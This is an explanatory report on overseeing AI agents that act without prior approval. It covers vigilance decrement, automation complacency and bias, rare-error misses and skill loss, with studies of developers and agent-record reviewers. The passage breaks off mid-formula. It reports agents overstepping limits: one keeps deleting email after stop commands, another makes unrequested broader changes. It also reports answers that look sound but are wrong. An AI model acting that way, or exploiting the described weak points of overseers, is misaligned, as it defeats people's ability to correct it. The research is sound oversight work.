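# Real-time oversight of AI agents that act without human review, and how to keep their overseers alert

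## What does it mean for an AI agent to act without human review?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. Most agents today run on a large language model, the same kind of software that powers chatbots. A chatbot can draft a letter or recommend a share, and an agent with the right tools can also send the letter and buy the share. Businesses now use agents to write and run code, answer customers, update records and move money, often without a person approving each step.

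An action is one step by which an agent changes something outside itself, such as sending a message, deleting a file or paying an invoice. Looking up an order or working out what to do about it is not an action. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, similarly divides agents' tools into those that read data (perception), analyse it (reasoning) and modify something in the outside world (action). An agent that can only read and reason may still mislead its user, but nothing changes until the user follows the bad advice. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* gives the example of an agent that may be safe at spotting a discrepancy in an invoice but unsuited to changing the supplier's payment details.

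The overseer is the person responsible for noticing and correcting an agent's wrong actions, which takes authority as well as attention. Daria Hvizdalova, head of AI adoption at the software company Make, told ITPro that no important workflow should run without a named owner who has the power to change or suspend it.

### Before, during and after the action

The phrase "without human review" is ambiguous because overseers can review an action before it happens, while it happens or afterwards.

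Under prior approval, a person must agree before the action happens. For example, an assistant drafts a reply to a customer and waits until an employee presses "send". Engineers often call this human in the loop. The person's approval may add little, even though this looks like the safest of the three arrangements. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that a person whose job is to approve a decision the computer has already made may supply only "a veneer of human oversight". People who face many similar requests may also stop reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue. Because approval works one step at a time, a user can also approve dozens of individually reasonable operations without ever approving their combined result, as Huang (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*.

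In live supervision, usually called human on the loop, the agent acts on its own while a person watches or waits for alerts and can intervene. Huang describes a case in which a researcher at Meta gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent, access to her email, and it began deleting messages in bulk. She noticed the error in time and sent stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she ended the process by hand. Manheim and Homewood argue that this kind of supervision requires the overseer to understand what the system is doing and to be able to step in before the harm occurs.

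Later review means that a person examines some or all of the actions after they have happened. For example, a shop manager might read through the previous night's refunds each morning and reverse the bad ones. Its value depends on whether anyone can still undo the action. Manheim and Homewood give the example of banks, which catch some fraud as it happens and some afterwards, in time to reverse the transaction. Deleting a backup or leaking a document can't be undone. Later review also needs a complete record. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, a hypothetical agent repairs a network fault at 4 a.m. and makes three other, broader changes. The person who reads the log in the morning sees the repair, assumes all is well and moves on.

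The same article calls reading the logs in the morning "human on the loop", even though the agent finished its work hours earlier. Manheim and Homewood put such checks in a separate category, "human after the loop". Writers use the loop phrases differently, so the plain names are less likely to be misunderstood.

Manheim and Homewood also distinguish control from oversight, which policy documents often conflate. Control acts before or during operation to prevent a failure, while oversight often works by detecting a failure, repairing it or giving someone a reason to avoid the next one. Live supervision involves both, because oversight meant to prevent harm needs a control to carry it out, such as a way to act on an alert.

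When people say that an AI agent acts without human review, they usually mean that nobody approves its actions beforehand. Someone may still watch it as it acts or read the log afterwards, or nobody may do either. Mondaq's *Governing AI That Acts, Part 2* traces this variation to the move from systems that advise, which left the final step to a person, to systems that act, for which the organisation has to choose where, if anywhere, to involve a person.

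### How far agents have moved from advising to acting

The share of "action" tools, a figure often used to represent this move, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, according to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026). The figure comes from Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and measures something narrower than it seems to.

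Stein gathered 177,436 tools from public servers built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which agents connect to outside software. A language model labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action. Fourteen human checkers each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. To estimate use, Stein took monthly download counts from two public software registries, which covered 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. The 27% and the 65% are shares of those downloads. The rise was steeper, from 21% to 71%, for tools published by registered companies. General-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer accounted for most of the growth. Stein also found 47 servers with tools for making payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

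Download counts, however, don't measure how often agents use a tool once it is installed. Stein had to assume that each installation of a server meant one use of every tool on it, and cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. Software and IT servers account for 90% of the downloads. Action tools make up only 36% of the tools published, while perception tools make up about half. The 65% figure is therefore decent evidence that people, especially software developers, increasingly install tools that let agents act, but it doesn't measure how much of what agents do is action.

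It also doesn't show how many of those actions went ahead without approval. Stein treats autonomy as a matter of configuration, since a user can set the same coding agent to ask before it runs commands or to work through many steps from a single prompt. Some evidence suggests that organisations are cautious. In a survey Stein cites of organisations that deploy agents, 68% restricted them, typically to ten steps at most before a person intervened. In a 2025 PwC survey reported by ITPro, 79% of 300 senior executives said their companies were adopting agents, but only 17% said agents were fully adopted across almost all workflows. Tools that let agents act are spreading quickly, and nobody seems to have a good count of how often a person approves what agents do with them.

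### Fifty refund agents

Suppose an online retailer has fifty agents that handle refund requests. Each takes 20 actions an hour, paying refunds, amending orders or writing to customers. One action in 1,000 is seriously wrong, such as a refund of $4,000 on a $40 kettle. The retailer and its error rate are invented, but Mondaq's *AI Agents Shouldn't Go Where Humans Cannot See* notes that badly designed service agents have already offered customers disproportionate refunds.

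Fifty agents taking 20 actions an hour each take 1,000 actions an hour in total, and therefore make one serious error an hour on average. If a person needs 30 seconds to read an action, reading each hour's actions takes 8.3 person-hours, so the retailer would need nine people reading without a break to find that one error.

The errors will be unevenly spread. If each of the 1,000 actions in an hour has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious error, about 37% of hours will have no serious errors (0.999^1000) and about 26% will have two or more. Assuming independence is optimistic, because agents built on the same underlying model share its faults, as Stein observes. A single bad update could make all fifty go wrong in the same way on the same afternoon.

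Psychologists and engineers sort each of an overseer's judgements into one of four outcomes, using terms that came from mid-twentieth-century research on radar detection.

| | The refund is wrong | The refund is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer objects | Hit | False alarm |
| The overseer lets it pass | Miss | Correct pass |

The hit rate is the share of wrong actions the overseer catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound actions the overseer challenges. The base rate is the share of actions that are wrong before anyone checks them, which is 0.1% for the retailer.

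When only 0.1% of refunds are wrong, overall accuracy is a useless measure of an overseer's work, because an overseer who approves every refund unread is right 99.9% of the time and catches no errors. Even a very good overseer, who catches 90% of the wrong refunds and challenges only 1% of the sound ones, would raise about ten false alarms an hour and catch an average of 0.9 wrong refunds.

Manheim and Homewood propose a rough score for organisations that have no other way to measure their supervision, which is coverage multiplied by detection multiplied by remediation. Suppose the retailer relies on later review. A manager reads a tenth of the actions, notices 80% of the serious errors among them and recovers the money in half of those cases. The score is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 4%. If the agents run around the clock, they make about 24 serious errors a day, and the manager corrects about one.

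### Behavioural reinforcement

Someone who checks refunds carefully will find nothing wrong 999 times out of 1,000. They see almost no reward for their care, while working faster shortens their queue immediately. Behavioural reinforcement uses repeated practice, tests, feedback and rewards to try to counter this incentive to rush and keep overseers checking carefully.

The idea of reinforcement goes back to experiments on animal learning. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that opened when the animal pressed or pulled the right device. The cats escaped faster over repeated trials, and Thorndike concluded that a response becomes more likely when something satisfying follows it. He called this the law of effect. From the 1930s B. F. Skinner built a research programme on the same regularity and defined "reinforcement" as a consequence that makes the behaviour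 before it more frequent. Under this definition, a bonus or a word of praise that leaves behaviour unchanged is not reinforcement, even if a manager intended it to be. A training scheme therefore reinforces careful checking only if people check carefully more often as a result, which has to be measured and can't be inferred from the scheme's name.

Workplace security training borrowed the word "reinforcement" and uses it more loosely. In a typical exercise, a company sends its staff a fake phishing email that imitates an attempt to steal a password. An employee who clicks the link gets an immediate correction, and one who reports the message gets thanks. *The Agentic Shift* (Townsend, 2026), an account of a House of Lords discussion that the training company KnowBe4 helped to host, describes the firm as moving from "static awareness training to behavioural reinforcement". In *From Awareness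 to Digital Workforce Security*, KnowBe4's Martin Kraemer (2026) explains the approach using Hermann Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve, which traces how newly learned material fades without repetition, and B. J. Fogg's model, in which people act when motivation, ability and a prompt coincide. He doesn't mention Thorndike or Skinner. Reinforcement here means frequent, well-timed reminders as much as it means reward.

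The same companies have begun to extend the idea to agents. Kraemer argues that employers now have to shape the behaviour of both their staff and the agents working beside them. KnowBe4's *Redesigning Security Culture for the Agentic Age* combines structural limits on agents with more attention to the judgement of human teams. The training firm Threatcop comes closest to the overseer's situation, since it treats a person's approval of an agent's work as a behavioural control that weakens over time. All of this is sales material, which shows how the phrase is now used but is not evidence that the method works on overseers. Phishing drills may also not carry over easily, because they teach people to be wary of an occasional message from a stranger, while the refund overseer has to stay wary of a system that resembles a colleague and is almost always right.

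### The claim

Better-trained people are only one possible answer, because a wrong payment can leave the bank before even the most alert overseer finishes reading it. Software can check actions as fast as agents take them, but someone has to tell it what to look for. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express, in *When AI agents slip the leash*, that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". Another option is to confine agents so tightly that they need little watching. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that such limits matter, but argue that relying on them alone means assuming someone can predict the failures, and that monitoring exists for the failures nobody predicted.

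Arguments of this kind lead to two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that when agents act without prior approval, their overseers stay alert and skilled only with continual practice, tests and feedback. The second is that the systems around the agents must be able to detect and stop a bad action while it is still happening.

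## Why do people who supervise reliable machines stop noticing failures?

Overseers need continual practice, tests and feedback only if people get worse at catching a machine's mistakes without them. Psychologists have studied this decline since the Second World War and have found that it can happen in several ways. Overseers may become less attentive after watching for too long, check a machine less because it is usually right, follow it even when other evidence contradicts it, miss errors because errors are rare, or forget how to do the work themselves. These problems often occur together, but they have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

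### Watching for too long

During World War II, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, which appeared as small blips on a screen. The observers were well trained and had strong reasons to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

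In 1948, Mackworth described the Clock Test, a simulated display he had built. A pointer moved around a blank dial in equal steps, one a second, and participants had to report when it jumped a double step, which happened only 12 times in 20 minutes. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. This decline in detecting rare events during a long watch is called the vigilance decrement. In later experiments with many other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

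*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University, reports that Mackworth also found he could reduce or remove the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the session or feedback on performance. Urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what exactly declines. Signal detection theory, which supplied the hits and false alarms in the retailer example, separates two possibilities. An overseer may become worse at telling wrong actions from sound ones, or may start to demand stronger evidence before objecting. The standard measures are

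d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the overseer tells the two kinds of action apart. The criterion c measures how reluctant the overseer is to object.

The very good refund overseer catches 90% of wrong refunds and challenges 1% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 3.6. Suppose that after an hour of false alarms they become more reluctant to object, with no loss of sensitivity, and their hit rate falls to 70%. Because d′ is still 3.6, their false-alarm rate must have fallen to about 0.1%. They now raise one false alarm an hour instead of ten, which probably feels like an improvement to everyone involved, but they miss 30% of wrong refunds, up from 10%.

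Many studies find that the vigilance decrement is this kind of shift. The National Academies suggest that people may be learning how rare the signals are, and that sensitivity falls only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast stream of events. *The vigilance decrement* raises a third possibility, that people sometimes stop watching for a while. Someone who is daydreaming makes no hits and no false alarms, so averaging these periods with attentive ones can make both measures appear to change.

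People also detect fewer signals when more events go past each minute, even when the proportion of signals stays the same. Adding more correct refunds to an overseer's screen should therefore make the wrong ones harder to catch, even apart from the extra reading it creates.

It is less clear whether the half-hour figure applies to people supervising AI agents. Mackworth's double step lasted only a moment, whereas a wrong refund stays on the screen and takes some thought to recognise. In some experiments, participants monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours and their performance hardly declined, although they missed signals throughout.

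### Checking less because the machine is usually right

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied people who, unlike Mackworth's participants, had a machine to help them. Forty participants flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed high or stayed low for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

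After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability, an effect called automation complacency. The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, which suggests that consistent performance may be enough to produce complacency, even when that performance is poor.

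The effect disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task, and they caught failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was. This suggests that people with several tasks shift their attention to the ones that seem to need it. Boredom is a weaker explanation, because it should be worse when people have nothing else to do. A refund overseer who also answers customers' emails has several tasks too, and the emails need replies while the agents appear to be working properly.

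In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later experiments and also concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found that it affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. This counts against the claim that practice keeps overseers alert. If practice helps at all, it probably has to include the machine's failures, since hours of supervising a working machine may produce the complacency.

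### Following the machine against other evidence

An overseer can also look at a machine's output and go along with it despite having better evidence available. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka distinguishes two resulting errors. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

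In the experiment, eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

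The students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events. Those with it missed 2.44, so they responded to 59% of the events, compared with 97% for the unaided group. (The report's text gives 65% for the aided group, which doesn't match its average.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six, although the correct information was on the same screen.

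On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Since they already thought the aid was less reliable than it was, a warning that "AI can make mistakes" is unlikely to be enough. Omission errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit in a simulation where nobody could be hurt, so the exact rates shouldn't be carried over to professionals. The comparison between the two groups is still strong evidence that the aid caused the omissions, because both groups faced the same six events.

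For the refund overseer, an omission error might be failing to open a $4,000 refund because the fraud filter didn't flag it. A commission error might be approving that refund because the agent noted that the customer was eligible, even though the order shown beside the note is for a $40 kettle.

### Missing what is rare

People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, even when no machine is involved and they have just started looking. This is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked observers to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects, like the contents of a bag in an airport X-ray. Observers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

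When the answer is almost always "nothing there", people get used to giving it and give it sooner, which is part of the reason they miss failures. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this as a bias in the motor response, meaning a physical habit of pressing "absent". This bias explains the misses only in some circumstances.

Expertise doesn't remove the problem. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe had specialists read the same breast cancer cases twice, once at the low rate of ordinary screening and once in a batch where cancer was common. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers at the low rate and 12% when cancer was common, according to HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The researchers explained in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have little voluntary control over this,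 so reminding yourself that the task is important doesn't help much. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) also cites evidence of the effect in airport security officers and in drivers looking for hazards.

The retailer's error rate of 0.1% is well below the 1% that Wolfe and colleagues tested. The nearest evidence comes from a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, but found those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27%. Players may have missed the rarest items partly because they were less familiar with what they looked like, a problem that overseers share. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that any particular sign of cancer can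 be ten times rarer than cancer itself. A wrong refund might also take different forms, such as a misplaced decimal point, a duplicate payment or a fraudster's invented story, and an overseer may go months without seeing a particular one.

### Losing the skill

Even an attentive overseer has to know what a correct action looks like. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why operators of automated industrial plants lose this knowledge. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest, including emergencies, to the operator. The operator no longer does the routine work that kept their skills fresh, so when something goes wrong, they have to take over out of practice and in harder conditions than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment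 in training.

Operators can also lose track of the current situation, even if they keep their skills. Someone called over by an alarm has to work out what state the plant is in, which someone who had been running it by hand all morning would already know. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that both losses now affect people who supervise AI agents, so overseeing an agent erodes the abilities it requires. Their position paper draws mostly on research into other kinds of automation.

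The best-known recent evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, began using AI to highlight possible growths in some colonoscopies but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

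This is worrying, but it doesn't establish that the doctors lost skill. The study was observational and had no comparison centres that carried on without AI, so other changes that winter, such as in workload or the mix of patients, could have contributed. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't recorded. Three months is also a short time to lose an ability built over thousands of examinations. The doctors might have kept the skill but searched less carefully because they were used to the software prompting them. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, then tested all of them unaided, could rule out many of these explanations. Retesting them after a few weeks without AI would help show whether they had lost the skill or had only got into the habit of searching less carefully.

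### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake, a role this report calls live supervision. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019.

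The operator had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, mostly down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up with about one second left. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and didn't correctly predict her path. It detected that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to then hold back emergency braking for one second, because the company was worried about false alarms. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

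The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency. The company prohibited operators from using phones and filmed them, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. A few months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

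After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking active and removed the one-second delay. Because Uber made these changes together and sold the division in 2020, we can't tell which of them mattered most. We also can't separate the psychological causes from a single crash. Watching a television show is a more deliberate lapse than failing to see a double step on a dial, although uneventful earlier trips may well have made it feel safe.

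### Is it rational to check less?

A person who checks a reliable machine less often may be using their time well, as Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in "Attention and Complacency" (2000). An ideal monitor would check each source of information only as often as its record of failure justified, and would therefore sometimes be looking elsewhere when a reliable machine failed. Missing the failure doesn't prove that the person was complacent. To prove complacency, researchers would have to show that the person checked less often than an ideal monitor would have.

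Some of the experiments support the objection. Skitka found that the students with the automated aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, so relying on the aid prevented more errors than it caused. The prevalence effect is probably adaptive in most of life too, as Evans and her colleagues acknowledge, since there is little point in searching long for things that are rarely there.

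Whether the objection holds for a particular overseer depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, h the chance that a careful check catches it, L the loss that catching it prevents and k the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

p × h × L > k.

Suppose the refund overseer earns $30 an hour, so that a 30-second check costs $0.25. With p at 0.1% and h at 90%, checking pays only if a typical error costs more than about $278. The overseer is therefore right to skim if the errors are duplicate refunds on $40 kettles, but should read every refund if the errors are $4,000 refunds that each lose $3,960. Whether the money can be recovered can matter as much as the size of the error. If the retailer can recover 95% of that $3,960 the next day, the loss falls to $198 and skimming makes sense again.

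The defence fails when errors are rare, costly and irreversible. Suppose that one action in a million permanently deletes a customer database and costs $1 million. Each check is then worth $0.90, more than three times what it costs. But an overseer would need to read actions for an average of about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work, to come across one such deletion. Until then, every check would seem like a waste of time. An overseer who learns rationally from experience will therefore check too little.

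The error rate, p, is also hard to estimate when errors are rare. Someone who has read 1,000 sound actions in a row might conclude that the agents are safe, but agents with an error rate of 0.3% would produce such a run about 5% of the time. An update can also change the error rate overnight. And the person deciding how carefully to check often bears the time and tedium of checking, k, while the employer or the customer bears the loss from a missed error, L. The organisation should therefore set the amount of checking, since the overseer's own experience is a poor guide to how much is needed.

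### What each problem would need

The remedies below follow from the causes, which doesn't mean that they have all worked in trials.

| Problem | Kind of remedy it needs | Example for the refund overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Shorter watches, breaks and fewer harmless events to inspect | Change overseers every half hour and filter out routine refunds |
| Automation complacency | Time for checking that other tasks can't take over | Give the customer emails to someone else during the watch |
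| Automation bias | Independent evidence before the machine's conclusion | Show the order and payment records before the agent's explanation |
| Prevalence effect | More frequent errors to find, with feedback | Plant known wrong refunds among the real ones |
| Loss of skill | Regular work without the machine | Have each overseer decide some refunds unaided every week |

Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of the several remedies for the prevalence effect that Wolfe and colleagues later tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. The bursts also raised false alarms, which is a drawback of planting errors.

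Behavioural reinforcement, through practice, tests and feedback, most directly addresses the last two problems in the table. Feedback also helped Mackworth's participants, but most other remedies for the first three problems change the overseer's shift, workload or screen. Weekly drills therefore leave much of the problem in place if an overseer must still watch fifty reliable agents alone while handling a busy inbox.

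## How well do people oversee AI agents now?

Psychologists studied inattentive overseers mostly with radar displays, flight simulators and medical scans. Researchers have begun to test people who supervise AI agents, usually programmers or other technology workers. Programmers were among the first to use agents heavily, and it is fairly easy to check whether code works.

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight work. Developers set limits on the agent before it starts, plan the task with it, watch it run and review the result. A study that only tests whether people catch mistakes the agent has already made will miss some of what overseers contribute, because good limits and a good plan prevent mistakes.

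Mitchell, Passi and colleagues note that some of the developers also took shortcuts by treating the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Interviews can't show how many mistakes get through this way. To count them, researchers need to know in advance which code is wrong.

### Code that is wrong but passes the checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. Participants asked a coding agent to write a function, and the agent put its code straight into their file. They could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent about it. Before they could submit the code, it had to pass automated checks, which the researchers had told them covered only basic functionality.

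The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, visibly wrong for another and silently wrong for the third, in an order that varied between participants. Visibly wrong code failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Silently wrong code passed the checks but broke one requirement. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done.

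One of the tasks resembled the refund overseer's work. The agent had to calculate what each member owed from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations, and its silently wrong code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily expose the error. But a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see it at once, because the total should have been zero.

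Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't, so asking them whether they were sure would have been nearly useless for identifying the tasks with remaining defects.

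In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, but in 23 tasks their extra checks were generic, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five others, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

| How far participants got with silent defects | Round one (36 tasks) | Round two (35 tasks) |
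|---|---|---|
| Did any extra checking | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| Recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Fixed the defect | 27.8% | 51.4% |

One participant who did catch a problem noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the function ignored capital letters. They wrote a test for that requirement, and the code failed it. To catch the problem, the participant had to pay attention and also work out what the existing checks had left untested.

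Fixing silent defects takes knowledge of the work. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Parasuraman and Manzey similarly concluded that simple practice with older kinds of automation didn't cure complacency.

The researchers also tracked participants' gaze with smart glasses and their heart rate with a watch, but neither was a reliable marker of good oversight. Time was more informative, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the defect. They were also not typing for a larger share of the time on tasks where they caught it (62% against 43%), which suggests that keystrokes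 are a poor measure of diligence.

### How far those results reach

Participants improved between rounds, which is encouraging for the idea that feedback keeps overseers alert. They did extra checking about equally often in both rounds, but in the second their checks were better targeted and they understood the results more often. The gains in recognising and fixing defects remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks (p = .005 and p = .009).

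Feedback may not have caused them, though. Every participant saw their results between rounds, so no comparison group did the second round without feedback. Practice with the interface could have helped, and so could suspicion. One participant said that failing a task made them think there "might be a trap in the questions". That suspicion is sensible in an experiment where a third of the tasks contain a hidden defect, but it might not last long in someone overseeing fifty refund agents that make one serious error in 1,000 actions.

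The catch rates depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants caught the refund defect in 9 of 12 tasks, but they caught the timetable defect, which wrongly merged back-to-back classes, in only 1 of 12. The overall rate of 39% is an average over six bugs, and a different six could have produced a very different rate. Defects were also far more common than in most real work, which should have made them easier to catch, given the prevalence effect. Low stakes probably reduced the catch rates, as one participant said they would have checked more if the tasks had mattered.

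Dissanayake and colleagues also asked whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. This difference (p = .046, exact test) may mean that alertness wears off after a single success.

This is weak evidence. The 1 in 11 comes from only six people, and two more catches would have tripled the rate to 27%. If we treat the 11 tasks as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 41%. Fading alertness also doesn't explain why the rate was so low. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the round's visible failure. If a failure makes people temporarily more alert, the rate should drift back towards 39% as the effect fades, but it fell far below that. Seeing the automated checks catch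 one fault may have made participants trust them more the next time the checks passed, or the result may be due to chance or the particular tasks. The researchers call the finding suggestive.

Their main result doesn't depend on any of this. People who could program, had the requirements in front of them and knew that the checks were incomplete still failed to fix 43 of 71 silent defects, mostly while feeling confident. A larger study might change the percentages a lot, but it seems very unlikely to show that the problem doesn't exist.

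### Judging an agent by its own account

An overseer can at least test code, but someone who asks an agent to find a price or fill a shopping basket often has only the agent's record of what it did. That record may include the agent's plan, a description of each step and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested how well people find errors in such records. Each had 12 participants and involved Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser under a person's supervision.

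In the initial study, employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at once. There were errors in one of nine completed attempts to add a pizza to a basket, five of ten to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said this somewhat defeated the purpose, but trusted it anyway.

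These are failures of the person and the agent together, so they don't isolate the quality of the oversight. The follow-up came closer. Participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct, with the help of one of three summaries:

- a flowchart of the agent's steps,
- a written explanation with links to the evidence, or
- a checklist of the task's requirements, with a list of assumptions the agent had made.

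When an answer was wrong, they judged it correctly 9 times out of 23 (39%) with the flowchart, 12 out of 23 (52%) with the linked explanation and 15 out of 23 (65%) with the checklist. Each summary came with its own set of questions, so the checklist may have had easier ones.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, or that they could imagine doing the task the same way. But an agent can follow a sensible process and still copy the wrong number from the right page. An overseer who reads only that a refund agent "checked the order, confirmed eligibility and issued the refund" can't tell whether it refunded $40 or $4,000.

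Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy hardly changed (0.18 standard deviations), though a study of 12 people can't rule out a modest gain. When they missed an error, the new interface left them 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. An organisation that judged the interface by its staff's speed and confidence would therefore have counted it a success.

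### What a 97% approval rate means

Laboratory tasks are short and artificial, so data on how people use agents at work is also useful. Some of the largest datasets come from Anthropic, an AI company whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask all users by default for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

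Anthropic suspects that developers who use Claude Code get approval fatigue. The agent can ask a developer for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and it waits until the developer answers. Most of the requests are probably harmless. Because clicking "approve" is quick and almost always turns out fine, people can easily get into the habit of approving requests without reading them.

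A high approval rate doesn't prove that this has happened, however. If p is the share of requests that a user ought to refuse, h the share of those that the user does refuse, and f the share of sound requests that the user refuses by mistake, then

approval rate = 1 − [p × h + (1 − p) × f].

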